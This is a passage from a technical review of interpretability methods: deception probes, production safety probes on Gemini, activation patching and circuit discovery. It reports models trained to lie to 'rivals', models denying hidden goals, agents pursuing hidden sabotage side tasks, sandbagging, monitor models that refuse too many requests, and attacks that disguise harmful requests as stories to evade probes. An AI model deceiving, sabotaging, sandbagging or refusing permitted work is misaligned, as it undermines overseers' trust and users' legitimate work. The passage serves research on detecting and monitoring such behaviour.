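| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last column is the most damaging to the earlier probes. All of those in the table scored well below 0.5, which suggests that they partly detect whether the model is following instructions. The one earlier probe that did well on this test, which is not in the table, scored 0.956 but ranked answers in the wrong order on other tests.

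### Why a truth probe can score below chance

A probe with an AUROC near zero ranks almost every pair of cases in the wrong order, which requires information about the truth. Jayabahu constructed a game in which a model trained to deceive produced this result, but the explanation was much more mundane than the model having learned to hide that information.

The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit to a user who claims to be an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

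| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is supposed to be truthful. In these conversations, the bit and the required answer are identical, so a probe for "what is true" and a probe for "what I am supposed to output" would train on the same activations with the same labels and be the same probe. More conversations with allies would not separate them, because the two labels agree on all of them. High selectivity would not help either, since it rules out memorization but not a second property that matches the labels.

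The researcher then applies the probe to rivals. If it picked up the secret bit, it works as intended. If it picked up the required answer, it gives high scores when the bit is 0 and low scores when the bit is 1, so its AUROC as a truth detector is close to zero. On rivals the two readings always satisfy

AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the bit.

A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.01 therefore predicts the required answer with an AUROC of 0.99. If the model always gives the required answer, we cannot tell from the data whether the probe tracks the requirement or the model's upcoming output.

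Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. The game assigned new letters to 0 and 1 in each conversation to keep the probe from just reading the next token. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same data, so the activations still encoded the truth. This second probe had about twice as much training data, which may explain some of the gain. At some earlier layers, the ally-only probe also ranked the rival cases correctly.

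The same ambiguity can make two seemingly accurate probes disagree. Jayabahu told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals in a series of differently worded prompts. For one wording, a probe trained on that wording and a probe trained on a reference wording were both perfect on conversations with allies, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. A researcher who retrains the probe for every condition could easily mistake this difference between probes for a change in the model.

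The game is simple, and since the prompt states the bit, the successful probe may just read a stored copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of user stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against copying. However, reward training failed to make the model lie reliably in that version. Jayabahu also does not show that this ambiguity caused the failures that other researchers have reported.

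A probe trained on Goldowsky-Dill's pairs could learn to detect the instruction rather than the lie. The label records which instruction the model received, which matches "the model lied" only when the model obeys. In one of Jayabahu's controls, probes could tell the two instructions apart even on responses that made no claim about the bit.

### Attempts at repair

The most direct fix is to include training cases that separate truth from the features that usually accompany it. Jayabahu added rivals. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions with system prompts that require the wrong answer, and their probe scored at least 0.900 in both role-play tests on all three models. Its perfect scores in the last three columns of their table are less impressive, because they designed the training data to remove two of those three confounders. There may well be other confounders. On Gemma 4, the "Did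 you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three reversed datasets but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. Mixed training also requires labeled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

Other researchers restrict the directions that a probe may use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained on Goldowsky-Dill's role-play data with Llama-3.1-8B and computed the 100 principal components of the activations, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. They used a language model to rate each component by whether the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring texts would carry over to other kinds of deception. Keeping the 19 best-rated components raised the AUROC on insider-trading reports from 0.706 to 0.881, but on sandbagging only from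 0.606 to 0.662. Choosing components using labeled test cases gave 0.929 and 0.832, so better selections than the language model's exist for both tasks.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, derived their directions from role-play instead. They had small Llama models answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker, and averaged the activations for each character. Probes that used only the three main directions of variation among these averages transferred better between most pairs of datasets, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

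In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) gave the method a harder test. They rebuilt the contrast between deceptive and honest characters for Llama-3.3-70B and applied it to Liars' Bench, a collection of lies produced by four open-weight models. In its hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can in fact answer. The original contrast scored 0.148 on these lies. The researchers then added characters who feign ignorance, along with honest counterparts. At each model's middle layer, this wider contrast beat probes trained on a single dataset for three of the four models, but adding random characters could produce a similar gain over the original contrast.

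The wider contrast also responded mostly to wording. When Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer.", the main character contrasts did no better on Llama than random directions could. A direction that contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer worked better, separating the identical replies on two models and narrowly on a third. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of six detectors caught half of the lies on any model.

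More data and larger probes have given the best results so far. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They mostly used falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the transcript, such as a tool's output, to avoid guessing at what the model believes. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens. It often reads them after a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and the final score is the difference between its scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

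They then tested their probes on lies that no reader of the text could detect. They had two models, each trained to have a known hidden goal, deny the same goal, which only one of them had. The large probe distinguished the two denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. In a wider test, probes identified transcripts containing a model's true goal with an AUROC of up to 0.997. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in this setting. These results are hard to explain by wording or by the prompt, and are strong evidence that earlier probes lacked, among other things, broad training data.

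Their results on sabotage are less decisive. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting agents pursuing a hidden side task, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. However, the agents had been told to pursue the side task, and the comparison left out some of the strongest monitors because those models blocked too many requests. The probes do need far less compute to run, though.

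Finally, developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, in ways that make probes on it fail.

### Probes in production

Google already uses probes on Gemini to catch users who want help with cyberattacks. Labels are easier to get for this task than for deception, because security experts can judge a request without knowing what the model believes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites another such task, detecting high-stakes conversations, where an attention probe rivaled fine-tuned language models while using up to a million times less computation.

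*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the work at Google DeepMind. The main difficulty was that real prompts differ from the training data, above all in length. The harmless long prompts in the tests averaged over 900,000 tokens, and training on prompts of that size took 22 times the resources. The team therefore trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The table shows the share of attacks each method missed and an overall error rate that weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

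| Method | Long prompts (%) | Multi-turn attacks (%) | Adaptive attacks (%) | Overall error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

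In these final results, the ordinary attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts, although the paper describes false alarms as a problem, but it missed most of the attacks. Scoring windows of ten tokens corrected the missed attacks almost as well as the compute-heavy training did. The choice of design also affected the error much more than the random seed did. Picking the best of 100 seeds lowered the error by less than a percentage point on average, whereas the best design beat the averaged linear probe by about four points.

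The windowed probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it makes sense to combine them in a cascade. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a low threshold, flags it if the score is above a high one, and passes the rest to Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although the uncertainty is large. Mahadik and Skapars report that most developers use such cascades because a probe alone would raise too many false alarms.

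Adaptive attacks remain a problem. To create the ones in the table, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise each harmful request as part of a story, and kept the cases where the model's response was harmful. The windowed probe missed 42.5% of them, about twice as many as Flash did.

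## Activation patching: testing which parts cause an output

A probe can find a property in an activation even if the model never uses that property. Activation patching tests which activations an output depends on by replacing an activation with one from another run. Researchers also call it interchange intervention or causal tracing, though "causal tracing" often refers to one particular version.

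### Patching one activation

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure with two prompts that differ in one fact. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome". The researcher then does the following:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
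2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one.

The usual measure is the logit difference, LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Then

score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75,

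so the patch moved the output three quarters of the way from "Rome" to "Paris". Repeating the last step for every layer and token gives a map of where the difference between the prompts matters.

The scores on such a map do not add up to 1, because later activations depend on earlier ones. Some scores are negative because some components make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of "Paris" partly because probability can miss these components. Scores can also exceed 1. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) patched two words of a film review in the model Pythia-410m and got scores of about 1.2, meaning the patch moved the output further than switching the whole prompt did. A destructive patch can change the logit difference while making something other than the two candidate answers the model's most likely output. *Test, then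 Route* (2026) therefore counts an answer as flipped only if the two candidates together still have at least 30% of the probability.

The choice of prompts determines what a patch can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates activations that depend on the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation locates those that depend on the language. A component that represents only that the answer should be a place would behave the same way for both landmarks, so patching with the first pair would miss it even if the answer depends on it.

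*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) is an example of careful current practice. Its researchers used 128 questions to choose which layers to patch, then tested those layers on 512 others, patching in both directions. As controls, they added random changes of the same size and replaced activations with themselves, which should have no effect.

### Restoring, corrupting and backup components

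The steps above restore a clean activation in a corrupted run. One can also copy a corrupted activation into a clean run. Restoring tests whether an activation is enough to bring the answer back, and corrupting tests whether the model can produce the answer without it. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the two tests can give different results when an output depends on two components, A and B.

| What the output requires | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
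|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Output breaks |
| Either A or B | Output recovers | No effect |

If the output requires both parts A and B, restoring A doesn't recover it while B is still corrupted. If either part is enough, corrupting A doesn't change the output because B still works.

Real models have backup components of this kind. A standard example is indirect object identification, where GPT-2 small must complete sentences such as "After Mary and John sat down, John handed the menu to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. If researchers disable them, later heads make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), 39% of the self-repair comes from two heads that normally lower the score of "Mary", because they lower it less once the name movers stop copying the name. Other heads contribute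 little in a normal run and start to help only after the name movers are disabled.

Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that other components make up for about 70% of what a disabled component contributed. A head that adds 2 to the logit difference would then appear to add only 0.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this self-repair on a million tokens of ordinary training text and found it in models of several sizes and families, especially in later layers. The repair was incomplete, so disabling an important head usually still has a visible effect, but that effect tends to understate the head's importance.

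Restoring can miss components too. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value reflects both words. Restoring the head alone does nothing, so this test would find the neuron but miss the head.

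Researchers use path patching to see how components connect. An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the changed activation, while path patching changes only what one chosen component receives. Suppose component A might influence the output entirely through component B, or might act on it directly while B amplifies the signal. Ordinary patching of A can have the same effect in both cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

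### What to replace an activation with

Researchers who don't want to construct a second prompt can set an activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. But zero is an arbitrary choice. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on most text and 12 on French text. Setting it to zero on a French prompt changes its output by 12, most of which is unrelated to French. Replacing it with its average, or with its value on an English version of the prompt, changes it by only about 2. The English version can also keep everything except the language the same, including the topic.

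Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such counterfactual prompts, partly because these tend to keep the model closer to states that occur naturally. But the prompts don't guarantee natural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of interventions often produce activations outside a model's natural range. Even if both runs are natural, a patched run can combine activations from them that never otherwise occur together.

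### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a new run for every component, which gets expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Let M(a) be the logit difference as a function of one activation a, and let δ be the change that a patch would make to it. The true effect and the estimate are

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a) and Δ̂ = ∇ₐM · δ.

The gradient ∇ₐM gives the rate at which M changes with each entry of a. A single backward pass, the same calculation used in training, computes the gradients for every component.

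The estimate assumes that M keeps changing at its initial rate. If a is a single number and M(a) = 4a − a², the gradient at a = 0 is 4. For a patch that moves a from 0 to 2, the estimate is 4 × 2 = 8, but the true effect is 8 − 4 = 4. When *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored connections between components for automatic circuit search, the estimates were also roughly twice the true effects on average, and they correlated only weakly with them (R² = 0.27).

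The method can also miss important components. An attention head that gives almost all its weight to one token hardly responds to small changes, so its gradient is close to zero, although a full patch could move its attention to another token. *AtP\** (2024) corrects for this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for later steps. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead adds the next term of the approximation,

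Δ ≈ ∇ₐM · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the example above, the extra term is ½ × (−2) × 2² = −4, which removes the error completely. In real models a smaller error remains. It may be enough to check a few components exactly, since *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2.

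### Tracing facts and editing them

The best-known use of patching is a study of factual knowledge by Meng and colleagues from 2022. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, explain its method, causal tracing, with a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands. The model GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores clean activations, usually for several neighboring layers at once, and measures

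tracing effect = p(Seattle | noise, activations restored) − p(Seattle | noise).

On average, restoring MLPs helped most in early-to-middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs retrieve the facts. They also developed an editing method, ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP's second matrix so that the model gives a new answer for a chosen subject.

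*Circuit-Diff* (2026) later reproduced the average pattern on Gemma-2-2B. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the peak at the same location in all four of its models, though it was weaker in those that fill in masked words rather than write from left to right.

The result depends on how the prompt is corrupted. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise. The peak was hardly noticeable when they instead swapped the subject for a similar one, and noise made it two to five times as high. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, but they do not claim that the original findings are illusory. Locations for individual facts are less stable than the average. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording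 of the prompt.

Hase and colleagues found that the tracing effect at a layer did little to predict whether editing a fact there would succeed. They compared the two for 652 facts that GPT-J knew, using ROME to make the edits. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

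These percentages are less informative than they look because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and the high figure for the choice of layer may come largely from the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the true answer despite the noise. Tracing predicted success somewhat on this task, but ignoring it and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

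Both results can be correct. Tracing measures which activations carry information in a particular run, while an edit only has to override the old answer somewhere before the output, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact is stored in the edited layer. Researchers still use tracing to choose layers, as in *Moir* (2026), which found that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

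### The subspace illusion

Many researchers want to locate a property more precisely than a whole activation, so they patch only a direction. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

a_patched = a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base) v.

Researchers often find the direction v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching such a direction can produce that output even when the model doesn't normally use the direction.

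Their example is a network with three hidden numbers that returns its input. For an input x, the hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and the output is the third number plus twice the second. The first number is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant because it would affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input through to the output.

The next patch goes from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden numbers are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their scores along v differ by 4/√2. Adding 4/√2 times v to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have transferred the input perfectly, but it didn't change the third number, the only one that normally carries the input to the output. The disconnected first number differed between the inputs, and patching along v turned that difference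 into a change in the dormant second number.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They trained two directions so that patching along either one would transfer which name comes first. One was in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the other was in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

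| What was patched | Layer 8 MLP (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model choose the right name. The residual stream direction passed both tests. It was also similar to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, which is independent evidence that the model uses it.

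The illusion may also explain why editing works in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to changing the activation along one direction. Such an edit can therefore work through a dormant direction in a layer unrelated to the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the test also rejects good directions. In the toy network, the obviously correct direction is (0, 0, 1). Part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), is disconnected, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching with only the rest, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

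That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaled to length 1, it gives the full 5, but so does the remaining part of the misleading direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test therefore can't separate the good direction from the misleading one, however one runs it. This problem matters less for GPT-2, where hundreds of directions in an MLP affect its output.

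Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that three components with an effect of that size could flip it reliably. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the experiments on facts came from a single pair of facts and probably would not work on others. They agree that directions like the one in the MLP are common, but call them a fact about the geometry of activations rather than an illusion, so the dispute is partly about words. Atticus Geiger coauthored both Wu and colleagues' reply and the published version of the paper it responds to, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

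Tanyel and Ayvaz have since explained why a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. Suppose switching prompts changes an activation by Δ = (1, 0), and the output's gradient is w = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ = 1. Patching along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ), which is 1.207 for the direction halfway between Δ and w. The perpendicular direction contributes −0.207, so the two effects add up to 1. The learned direction has the larger effect because it leaves out a component that lowers the output, not because it isolates the property better.

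DAS is usually trained to make the new answer as likely as possible, which rewards this. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions in fourteen models to match the effect of switching the whole prompt. This removed most of the excess at the last activation before the output. Inside the models, ordinary DAS even found effects at places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend always reporting the whole-activation result for comparison. By that standard, the 140.7% in the table is no better than the 123.6%, although this doesn't affect the other evidence for that direction.

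### Matching a model to an algorithm

Patching can also test a hypothesis about the entire computation. In causal abstraction, the researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether swapping values has the same result in both. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a safeguard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internals.

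Suppose a network receives two pairs of symbols and must answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. A possible algorithm computes P, whether the first pair matches, and Q, whether the second pair matches, and answers "true" if P and Q are equal. For the input A, B, C, C, P is false and Q is true, so the answer is "false". For the input D, D, E, F, P is true, and using this value of P in the first computation changes its answer to "true". If the researcher has found the part of the network that represents P, copying that part's activations from the second input's run into the first's should also change the network's answer to "true". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

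A variable may not line up with individual neurons, so DAS learns a rotation of the activations. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the method as rotating both activations, swapping the chosen part, and rotating back.

Rotations are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if these maps are unrestricted, essentially any algorithm matches any network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. Like a complex probe that learns the task itself, a powerful enough map can then identify the inputs from the activations, work out the algorithm's answer, and insert an activation that produces it.

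Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in practice when they trained non-linear maps on Pythia models that had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, a large non-linear map was almost perfect at every stage of the model's training, whereas the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly with the model's ability.

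Testing on new data helps show whether a map has found a general mechanism. The non-linear map failed on test sentences with names absent from the training data, so it had not found one. But good performance on held-out data is not sufficient evidence, because the perfect scores on random models also came from held-out sentences, with familiar names. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps where there is reason to think the model represents the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

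It is unclear how often language models require non-linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly, although some small networks trained on artificial tasks do.

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some combine causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable in the researcher's hypothesis. In one test, a map more flexible than a rotation made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. But plain rotations failed to recover meaningful variables in tasks that required a more flexible map.

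## Finding circuits and checking them

Activation patching can score every part of a model, but the scores don't show how the parts work together. Researchers therefore look for circuits, the connected sets of components that produce particular behaviors. The obvious test of a proposed circuit is to disable everything outside it and see whether the model still behaves the same way.

### The indirect-object circuit

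In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does the indirect-object task, which involves completing sentences such as "After Mary and John sat down, John handed the menu to" with "Mary". Over many such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. The researchers attributed this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which together find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other.

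| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | Record that the previous word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Record the same thing by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | The last word | Read this record and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
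| Name movers | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | The last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | The last word | Copy the name if the name movers are disabled |

The researchers worked backward from the output with path patching. They first found the three name movers and calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then searched for heads that affect the name movers' attention, found the S-inhibition heads, and repeated the process back to the start of the sentence. The S-inhibition heads pass on mainly the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself.

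To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, or 87% of it.

This test can miss backup components, because a circuit with only one of two interchangeable mechanisms still passes. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness. If F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the model, then disabling any set of heads K in both should leave

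|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

small. It was small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst possible set found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, which is closer than the full circuit's, yet it was plainly less complete. The account also says little about the MLPs, although disabling all of them after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

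The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added, GPT-2 gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the extra mention was of "John". Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

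### Automatic search

Later methods search for circuits automatically. They usually treat the model as a graph. Each component reads the sum of what all earlier components wrote, so there is an edge from every component to every later one. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B. The score of an edge is the average effect of patching it:

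a = average over prompts of [L(e replaced by e′) − L(e)].

Here e is the vector that one component contributes to another's input, e′ is the corresponding vector from a run on a corrupted prompt, and L is a measure such as the logit difference.

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts at the output and works backward. It patches each edge in turn and removes the edge if the output hardly changes. Exact scoring takes two runs for each edge on each prompt, so 100 prompts on GPT-2 small would require about 6.5 million runs.

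Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient shortcut of attribution patching to edges:

a ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L.

The estimate is poor when the gradient changes between the clean and the corrupted value. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the gradient over m steps between the two prompts:

a ≈ (e′ − e) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m,

where z and z′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. In the earlier example, where a patch moved a from 0 to 2 in 4a − a², the gradient at 0 gave an estimate of 8 for a true effect of 4. Averaging the gradients at 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 gives 2.5 and an estimate of 2 × 2.5 = 5, and more steps bring it closer to 4. In a real model an error remains, partly because moving the embeddings changes every edge at once.

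Either method scores all edges in a fixed number of runs. The researcher then keeps the edges with the highest scores, often the smallest set that reproduces at least 80% or 85% of the model's behavior.

These averages hide a lot of variation between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact scores for GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. When they used EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

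### What a faithfulness score depends on

Faithfulness is how much of the model's behavior a circuit reproduces. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. Wang and colleagues' 87% is the simpler ratio 3.10 / 3.56, which amounts to assuming that m(∅) is zero. If the fully ablated model had instead scored −1, the same circuit would have a faithfulness of 4.10 / 4.56 = 0.90.

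The method of ablation matters more. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the indirect-object circuit's faithfulness again with other reasonable settings. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score. When they also respected the token positions in the circuit, the median was well over 100%, although this setup matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis best. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages and ablating at every token position both lowered the score. Averaging each prompt's percentage gave a higher score than taking the percentage of the averages. The score also varied so much between prompts that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

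These choices partly determine what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer built by hand to output the share of letters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each letter. Patching that edge from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt, so by this test the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. Setting the edge to zero destroys the position information, so by that test it does belong. An earlier study had used search algorithms that patched from other prompts but scored them against the circuit defined by zero ablation, which made them appear to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the scoring, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

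A score above 1 can also mean that the ablation has put the answer into the circuit. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the indirect-object circuit on sentences that repeat "Mary" as well as the other name, so ruling out repeated names should fail.

| Mentions of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
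|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit does much better than the model it is supposed to explain. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second "John", because the other paths hardly mattered on the original sentences. Testing the circuit disables those other paths, so the heads can't detect that "Mary" is repeated and always mark "John" as the name to avoid. In the full model, at least one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the two names.

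Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the altered sentences. The circuits they found contained every head in the original circuit and shared 92% and 85% of their edges with it. The list of heads therefore carried over to the altered sentences better than the three-step algorithm did.

### Do repeated searches find the same circuit?

Méloux and colleagues tested the stability of EAP-IG on three standard tasks and three models. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 15 have an overlap of 15 / 25 = 0.6.

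They redrew each dataset 100 times by sampling its prompts with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the prompts each time and repeats others. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561, compared with 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts and 0.790 when they generated new prompts of the same kind. Resampling therefore changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did, although later papers cite this study for the claim that paraphrasing changes circuits markedly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the tasks, in which the model must make a verb agree with its subject.

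Changing the search settings had an even larger effect. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct must complete a year with a later one, the overlap with a reference circuit fell as low as 0.086. This is partly because that circuit had only 10 edges and the reference had 28, which limited their overlap to at most 0.36. On the indirect-object task, every Llama circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits this poor would be expected to differ from each other, so we can infer little from this finding about circuits that reproduce the behavior well. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8.

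Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, build stability into the search. They run any search algorithm on many random subsets of the data and let the runs vote on each edge. If the share of runs that include an edge is above a threshold τ, the edge stays. If the share that exclude it is above τ, it goes, and otherwise the method abstains and leaves it out of the circuit. With high statistical confidence, the decisions to keep or drop an edge would then be the same for any dataset that differs by at most

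r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down,

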